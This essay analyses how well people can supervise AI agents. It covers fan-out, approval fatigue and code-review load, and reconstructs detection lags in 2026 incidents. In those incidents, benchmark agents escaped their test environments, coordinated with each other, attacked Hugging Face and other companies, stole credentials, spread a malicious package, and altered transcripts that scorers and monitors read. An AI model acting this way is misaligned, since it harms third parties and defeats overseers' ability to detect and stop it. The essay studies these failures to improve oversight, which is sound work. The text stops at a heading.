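Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can operate at once *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then

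fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each machine can run alone for 30 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes, one person can look after 30/5 + 1 = 7 machines. She checks the first, spends the next 30 minutes checking the other six, and returns to the first when its 30 minutes are up.

The formula assumes that the machines are all alike, that none of them needs help while she is busy with another, and that she spends no time switching between machines or doing other work. Measured values vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in tests by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, a figure they thought depended heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue exercise, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. By the formula, each robot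 took up about 43% of its operator's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't.

Some programmers supervise several agents in much the same way. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. To keep up with four, he must be able to leave each one alone for about three times as long as a check takes.

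The formula is unreliable when an agent's errors are hard to see. A robot that gets stuck stops moving, so its operator soon learns how long she can ignore it, but an agent that misreads a supplier's prices keeps paying invoices at the usual pace. Its supervisor may decide that she can safely leave it alone for 30 minutes simply because she has never noticed a problem after that long. If a single command could delete the ledger, the true neglect time is zero, and the formula gives a limit of one agent per supervisor.

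The time needed to check an agent also varies, because the supervisor has to read whatever the agent did while she was away. After 30 minutes alone, the fast accounts agent has made 500 payments, which take her five hours to check. Fan-out is then 1.1, so she can supervise one agent, provided it waits for her to finish. Coming back sooner doesn't raise fan-out, because she has fewer payments to check but also less time for other agents. For clerks who make 10 payments an hour, the same calculation gives a fan-out of 11.

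Even a small job can leave a long record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five agents worked together to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them, and would still have to check whether the answer was right.

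### How attention fails

People who watch for rare events get worse at it quickly. Between 1948 and 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional irregular jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply within the first 30 minutes and then stayed low, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). A supervisor who spends all afternoon watching payments for the one in a hundred that is wrong has a similar task.

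People also rely too much on automated help. The same article describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. They missed 41% of the problems the aid didn't flag, while participants without the aid missed 3%. This suggests that a supervisor will look less carefully at a payment run if the agent has just reported that every invoice matched. It doesn't show that people with an aid perform worse overall, because the comparison covers only problems the aid didn't flag.

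Over months or years, supervisors may lose the skill that checking requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her point to agents. For example, a supervisor who hasn't matched an invoice herself for two years may no longer notice that a price is odd.

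Asking for approval before each step doesn't solve the problem, because approving can become a habit and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

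Habit explains only part of this result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, by planting a dangerous command, the experiment measured how often people approve a request they should refuse, which ordinary usage data can't show. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

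### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

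| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. AI doesn't account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

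The effect on reviewers is clearer. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the total grew, so about nine times as many went through with no human review.

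The extra work left reviewers less time for everything, including code their colleagues wrote without AI. They still checked the agents' work. For the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid (*reverted*) an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also more likely, by almost the same amount, to open a new feature.

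These are weak tests of whether reviewers missed more errors. People revert a change only after noticing something wrong with it, so a company that checks its code less carefully could have more faults and no more reverts. The merge rate is no better as a sign of quality, because the review that decides what to merge had become more lenient or automatic. The researchers had no records of incidents or security flaws. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read carefully and found nothing to criticise, though the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which should have given them more to comment on.

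*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to separating habit from workload because it follows the same 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of people's pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either. The paper attributes the change to habituation under a growing workload. The reviewers may instead have learned which changes from agents were safe, and ruling that out would require a count of the faults they let through.

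In public code projects, the rate of human review varies with who submits the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before they could have used such agents, so the fleets probably explain only part of the low rate.

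Other research suggests that agents' work takes more effort to review properly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Using AI to review code saves some reviewing time but creates new things to check. In the developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents checked whether the AI's comments on a pull request were valid.

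### Checking afterwards, during and before

An organisation can supervise an agent by auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live or steering it before it starts. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, saw difficulties with all three in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks.

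One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The team found the problem only when they went through the agent's steps. An accounts supervisor who compared only the month's total with the budget could miss errors in the same way, if an overpayment to one supplier happened to cancel out an underpayment to another.

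Auditing the steps catches this kind of error, but it may already have caused damage by then. To monitor work in progress, a supervisor needs a sign that she can read quickly. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used one when an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. He plotted the movement of the left and right front legs together. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

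That plot would not reveal every error. Video frame numbers start at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, another programming language. If the agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, every label would shift by one frame and the plot would still look right. The team examined the agents' runs only after they had finished, so the case shows what a supervisor might look for, but not how often she would catch it in time.

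Steering takes up the supervisor's time before the run. The team argued about how much of the method to explain to the agent. With short instructions, the agent had to choose its own method and sometimes made wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions prevented some mistakes, but the scientists had to do much of the thinking themselves. The accounts supervisor would face the same trade-off if she tried to list every way a supplier might quote a price.

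Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Wiener made a similar argument in 1960. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, whose staff were looking for agents' mistakes. Supervisors with other work to do would probably find fewer mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi wrote with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, makes a stronger claim, that oversight "degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise an agent while doing their own work, and the information they need is scattered across plans, logs and messages. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper recommends training people to recognise fatigue and rotating supervisors to protect their attention.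 It is a position paper that draws on earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of automation, and it doesn't measure how fast supervisors of agents lose their skills.

Supervision becomes even harder when agents work with one another, because supervisors have to follow the messages between agents as well as each agent's actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures.

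### Skilled supervision or inattention

Experienced agent users may approve fewer steps because they have learned to supervise better. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people tend to stop reviewing each action as they gain experience with Claude Code, and step in only when they need to. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, an unofficial site, new users let Claude approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

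Several facts support the favourable reading. Someone who doesn't have to click through 50 routine requests has more attention left for the important ones. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it submits for approval, which suggests they check a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. Kai, the engineer with three or four sessions, goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

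But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more attention. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if the user were paying less attention. People may also interrupt to add a detail they had forgotten. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the move to automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they are a poor comparison for beginners.

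Researchers can't tell skill from inattention unless they know which turns needed an interruption. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 turns, and two supervisors each interrupt 9 turns. One stops 8 of the 10 mistakes, while the other interrupts at random and stops about one. Both interrupt 9% of turns, so Anthropic's figures could describe either supervisor.

Experiments with planted errors would provide the missing information. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command tested people who approved each step, and a similar one could test people who let the agent run and interrupt it when they see fit. It would have to record whether and when they stepped in, because an interruption is useless once the database has been deleted. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether experience made them better supervisors, without the distortion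 from users who gave up. A company like the one that He and colleagues studied could also check whether its reviewers commented on the riskiest pull requests or on those that arrived when they were less busy.

The accounts office could run a small version of this test itself. Each month it could add 40 false overpayments to the agent's records, without moving any money or telling the supervisor which ones they are. If she finds 20 of them after an average of two days, the firm has a first estimate of its detection lag for half of such errors, and knows only that the lag for the rest is longer than the test.

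## Time to detection in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic learned their detection lag from real incidents in 2026, rather than from a check they had scheduled, such as planting false overpayments. In these incidents, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems. In the best-documented cases, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

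A developer may notice an incident long after it has ended, and the affected organisation may find out before the developer does. The table therefore gives separate dates for when the incident ended, when the developer noticed it and when the affected organisation found out. "Unknown" means only that the accounts used for the table do not contain enough information to fill in the entry.

| Incident | First divergent act | Developer noticed | Activity stopped | Affected party learned | Scale and what the agents reached |
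| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | By 13 July, from its own monitoring; learned the source on 20 July | About 700 agents; production systems, credentials, five datasets, four private code repositories |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Unknown | 27 July or later | 4 test runs; credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data |
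| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Unknown | 27 July or later | 1 run; harmful code ran on 15 systems, and a security company lost credentials |
| Research model (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Date unknown; the model stopped itself | 27 July or later | 1 run; about 9,000 targets scanned, one company's application entered |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | Unknown | By 9 September | A third party's system |
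| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | Unknown | 10 September | Access to the portal; number of agents unknown |
| Gemini (Google) | May | By September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Eleven and a half days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, began in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks for AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in early July. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

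According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on Wednesday 8 July and obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery, eleven and a half days after the agents had reached the internet. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to notice and stop the agents within the first 76 hours.

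The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems in later runs of the benchmark, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that enquiry to 16 July.

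OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the server that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

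These warnings make it hard to say how much of the delay was detection lag. If OpenAI "noticed" on 27 June, the 22 days until it began stopping the tests for good on 19 July were containment lag. But it may be fairer to count the July attack as a new failure, because it came from new test runs that used a different weakness, after a repair that OpenAI had presumably thought sufficient. Either way, the staff who responded in June had the relevant facts but did not see their importance. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

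OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Three minutes before the responders began, an agent solved a task in the way the benchmark intended. OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the main model's family by 23 July, then found one more version on 29 July.

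OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the pace of 19 July, that would have left enough time to stop the tests. But OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI supplied the dates on which its staff noticed problems. METR's investigators worked at the company for six days, but OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation process was also outside their scope, so METR could not confirm how the warnings were missed or what happened on 19 July.

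### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the agents sooner than OpenAI did, although it could not see their reasoning and did not know who was running them. At most 58 hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's production secrets and the end of the attack on Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system whose model was still unknown.

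The company later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That averages about 163 actions an hour, far fewer than the 960 steps an hour that *SAFETY SENTRY* measured for a single GPT-5.5 agent. The record is incomplete because it comes mainly from one outside machine that the agents had taken over. Still, the attack lasted days and left people time to respond, unlike the deletion of 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

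Many of the actions should also have been noticeable. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on a company blog, Hugging Face gave the alerts too low a priority and did not connect them during the attack.

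It is unclear when someone at Hugging Face understood what was happening. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday. The company's statement that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week" suggests Sunday or Monday. Both could be right if software flagged the activity on Saturday and nobody connected the signals until later.

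The weekend timing helped the agents, though nothing suggests that they chose it deliberately. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server at 16:07 on Saturday and had administrative access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem. An unwatched weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning, like the one in the accounts office, would last almost five times as long as the agents needed to gain that access.

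### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents, beginning on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the end of 24 July. The earliest dated from April.

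Anthropic had logged what its models did and needed about a day to find the incidents once it looked, so the delay came from not looking sooner. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. US Representative Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates are consistent with that judgement, though it comes from a critic.

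A person reading transcripts at random would have had little chance of finding the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer would have to read about 15,000 transcripts for an even chance of seeing one of the six. This would take about 2,500 hours at ten minutes each, more than a full working year. Anthropic instead searched with AI agents, which was fast but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

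OpenAI's agents would have been much easier to find by sampling. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands it launched used the message board. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had between about a 50% and 95% chance of including at least one of these agents. A reviewer would probably have recognised the problem, since one agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But someone would have had to read the transcripts while the tests were running, and most of the messages were posted within a few days.

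OpenAI could also have read selectively. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who concentrated on agents stuck on these tasks would have found problems sooner than one who read at random, though OpenAI worked out the 93% figure only afterwards.

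Reading all the records was difficult even after the attack. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse them, relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Hugging Face used a language model to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

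The records were also not completely reliable. The agents expected the benchmark's scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors and scorers ultimately used. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. If agents can change the copy that a supervisor reads, reading it sooner may not be enough to detect what they did.

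### How the activity ended

People at Hugging Face ended the attack there, but it had already begun to slow. According to METR, activity peaked on 11 July, and many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR does not know. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack and played no part in stopping it, but it did stop the later attack on its own systems.

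None of Anthropic's incidents ended because someone at Anthropic noticed it. The research model concluded that its target was a real company's system and stopped. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security system removed it about an hour later. By then the package had run on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and there the package collected credentials that Mythos 5 used to get further into the company's infrastructure.

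The four Opus 4.7 runs are more troubling because the model recognised at some point in each that it was dealing with a real company, yet none of the runs stopped for that reason. Anthropic does not report what ended them. They most likely finished or reached a limit built into the test.

A shorter containment lag would not have reduced the losses in Anthropic's cases, because the activity ended before anyone at the company noticed it. The losses depended on how long each test lasted and on what the agent needed for its task. A test usually ends by itself, but an agent in continuous use, like the one in the accounts office, would keep causing losses throughout the detection lag.

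The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either, even though one of the three incidents exposed a database of production data. Copying data leaves the original in place, so the owner may see no sign of it. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, came to light within minutes because the data was gone. The agents at Hugging Face also avoided visible damage. Forlini quotes an employee who found that they had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services.

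### Noticing and telling

The next table shows separately how long the developer took to notice and how long it then took to tell the affected party. Where only a month is known, the table gives the range of possible lags.

| Incident | From first act to developer noticing | From noticing to stopping | From noticing to telling the affected party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours, until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 1 day |
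| Anthropic's first three | Up to about 16 weeks | None, as the activity was over | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | 6 to 8 months | None, as the activity was over | Less than 6 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 6 to 11 weeks | Unknown | 10 to 40 days |
| Gemini | At most 5 months | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly all of the ten-day delay in informing Hugging Face came before OpenAI noticed. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Tom's Hardware's headline that OpenAI "took ten days to tell" Hugging Face could give the impression that the company withheld the information. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by watching its agents more closely, but hardly by being more open about what it knew.

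Anthropic also took a long time to notice the incidents but disclosed them quickly. It identified the first three on Friday 24 July, tried to contact the affected organisations the following Monday and published its account that Thursday. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published. That organisation's containment lag continued because it could not replace stolen credentials or check its systems until it knew about the intrusion.

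In the Medicare case, reporting the incident took a larger share of the total time. The access occurred on 18 June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September. If OpenAI first learned of the access in August, between 10 and 40 of the 84 days passed after it did. A developer may need some of this time to check its facts and identify the right authority, so the dates alone do not show that anyone held the report back.

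The dates for Gemini give even less information about time to detection. Google confirmed in September that the incident had happened in May, but it could have noticed the incident at any time in between. Treating the whole period as a detection lag would probably make Google's monitoring look worse than it was and its disclosure look faster.

Public disclosure also sped up detection elsewhere. Without OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic might not have searched its records that week, and the three organisations would have remained unaware for longer. Anthropic later found the fourth incident while preparing for METR's outside review. AI developers can warn one another this way only if the first to find a problem discloses it publicly or to competitors.

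### Cases that someone found

It is hard to estimate from these incidents how often agents do such things, because nobody can count the undetected cases. Tests with a known number of runs are more useful. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, about 8% of the total. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and removed its cyber safeguards.

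Neither the 8% nor Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 reliably estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The two sets of tests gave models different opportunities to do so, and Anthropic's figure includes only what its search found. Safeguards also affect the rate. When OpenAI repeated its hacking tests with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use, it found that attacks on surrounding infrastructure could become more than a hundred times rarer. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests suggest.

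The published accounts have also changed repeatedly. Hugging Face corrected its report to say that the agents had broken into a customer's program on the cloud service Modal, not Modal itself. OpenAI first called its unnamed model "pre-release", then said it was an internal prototype. The date of Anthropic's earliest known incident moved from April to January. Further corrections could change the lags in the table.

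All the known detection lags are shorter than the 12-month median for employee fraud, but the incidents are too recent for this to show that people notice agents sooner. An incident from January 2026 that was found by early October can have a lag of at most about nine months, and the slowest cases will appear only later. The fraud data have no such limit because they cover schemes that began in any year.

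Unlike the employees in the fraud data, Anthropic's agents were trying to complete tasks the company had set them, and it had told them they had no internet access. Human penetration testers, whom firms pay to attack their systems within agreed limits, would be a closer comparison. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did to upload its package would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. Researchers could check this by giving people and agents the same exercise, with the same accidental route out of it, and recording how many go beyond the limits and how soon a supervisor notices.

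## Limits that hold down losses before detection

Anthropic's incidents were over before anyone at the company noticed them, but a limit set before the tests began might have reduced the damage. Such limits work even when nobody is watching, so they suit an agent that runs all weekend.

### Caps on actions and spending

A rate cap lowers *r*, the number of acts an agent carries out in an hour, by setting a maximum. If the agent was working faster than its reviewers could check, the cap also raises *p*, the chance that someone notices a given divergent act. The table reruns the worked example for the agent that works day and night and overpays 1% of invoices by €50. Reviewers can check 100 payments an hour, and the firm normally takes a day to stop the agent.

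| Change | Divergent acts up to first notice | Divergent acts from notice to stop | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 240 | €17,000 |
| Cap of 100 payments an hour | 10 | 24 | €1,700 |
| Stop one hour after notice | 100 | 10 | €5,500 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | €550 |

With both changes, the agent costs the firm €550, only €10 more than the employee, and still makes ten times as many payments an hour. If the firm can make only one change, the cap is better. At full speed, the intervention window is likely to close before anyone notices a problem, so even a quick stop comes too late. The cap extends the window from five hours to 50, which leaves enough time for both detection (ten hours on average) and containment (24 hours).

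Capping the agent at the reviewers' pace of 100 payments an hour cuts its output by nine tenths. Slowing it further saves much less. Halving the rate from 1,000 payments an hour to 500 reduces the expected loss by €8,500, while halving it from 100 to 50 reduces the loss by €600. These figures assume that reviewers work around the clock. If they make 100 checks an hour for only eight hours a day, the cap would have to be about 33 payments an hour for them to check everything.

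A spending cap limits the total loss but does little about small errors. If the average invoice is €1,000, the fast agent correctly pays out about €1 million an hour, so a cap high enough to let it do its job would not catch the €500 it overpays in that time. The cap would stop an agent that paid the same large invoice a thousand times. Neither kind of cap helps if the agent's first action of the hour is to delete the ledger.

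### Credentials that expire

Narrow credentials lower *h*, the harm per act, and the total an agent can reach. An expiry time also limits *T*, the hours the agent works between notice and stop, because access ends whether or not anyone responds. In the earlier example, the fastest agent lost €31,500 while the office was empty from Friday evening to Monday morning. If its login had expired an hour after the supervisor left, it would have lost €500.

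Somebody then has to renew the login on Monday. A firm that tires of this may let the agent renew its own access, but then the expiry date no longer limits that access. Expiry is most useful for credentials that people have forgotten. If Crane's token for managing domains had expired after each use, it probably would not have worked when PocketOS's agent found it. But that agent's deletion took nine seconds, so no practical expiry date can prevent the misuse of a token that is still valid.

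### Delays and approvals

The firm can also lower *h* by delaying an act's effect so that the act can still be cancelled. Suppose the bank holds every payment for a day before sending the money, and the firm cancels all held payments when it stops the agent. The 240 overpayments made between notice and stop then cost nothing, and the expected loss falls from €17,000 to €5,000. With a two-day hold it falls to about €450, less than the employee's, although the agent still works at full speed. The firm stops the agent after 34 hours on average, so even the first overpayment is usually still on hold.

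The hold helps only if reviewers check the payments during it, and it makes every supplier wait two days longer. When the firm stops the agent, the bank could be holding 48,000 payments, about 480 of them wrong, and someone would have to find the wrong ones. A firm can restore a deleted file from a copy, but some acts can't be held or reversed in any useful way, such as sending a customer list to a competitor.

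The firm can require a person's approval for irreversible acts, which works best if such acts are rare. If one payment in 200 goes to a bank account the firm has never paid before, the supervisor receives five requests an hour and can spend several minutes on each. If she had to approve all 1,000 payments each hour, she would have 3.6 seconds for each and might soon approve them out of habit. The agent also has to wait when she is away, and the firm has to know in advance which acts are irreversible. Crane thought his token only managed domains, so he could not have known to require approval for deletions.

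### Automatic monitors and halts

A monitor is a program that checks an agent's acts as they happen. It can raise *p* even if it misses most errors, because it checks every act. In the example, reviewers check a tenth of the payments and recognise 10% of the overpayments among them. A monitor that recognises only 5% but checks every payment would cut the average number of overpayments, up to and including the first one noticed, from 100 to 20.

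If the firm still took a day to respond, the expected loss would be €13,000. If the monitor could halt the agent itself, the loss would be €1,000. An automatic halt reduces *T* to almost nothing, but false alarms would also stop the agent. If the monitor wrongly flagged one correct payment in 1,000, it would raise about one false alarm an hour and one true alarm every two hours. With two out of three halts caused by false alarms, staff might start switching the agent back on without checking. The firm could instead slow the agent to 100 payments an hour after an alarm and stop it only when a person confirms the problem.

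Gardhouse and colleagues point out that somebody has to anticipate and specify the events that trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when an agent is working in new situations.

A monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may miss the agent's errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this by dividing how often the monitor misses the agent's errors by how often it misses errors from another source. A ratio of 1 means the agent and monitor fail independently. A higher ratio means the monitor is worse at catching the agent's errors than those from the other source.

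Testing a monitor with planted errors can make it look much better than it is. Suppose half of the accounts office's suppliers quote prices per item and the other half per box. The agent pays the first group correctly but overpays 2% of the second group's invoices, or 1% overall. The monitor misses 10% of overpayments on per-item invoices and 90% on per-box ones. If the firm plants equal numbers of false overpayments in both groups, the monitor will miss half of them. But all the agent's real overpayments are on per-box invoices, so the monitor misses 90% of those, 1.8 times the rate in the test.

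Using a different model as the monitor helps, though less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Ghanem cites a 2026 preprint by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and found that many failed on the same inputs. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another preprint, Nogueira and colleagues combined five versions and got less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Buying the monitor from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors, because companies train their models on much of the same public data.

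Ordinary programs with fixed rules don't learn these blind spots. If each purchase order includes a total, a few lines of code can block any payment above it, which would prevent many of the overpayments in the example. But fixed rules reliably catch only the errors their programmers anticipated, so this check would fail if the order gave only a price per box or if someone had entered the wrong total.

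### Limits on automated trading

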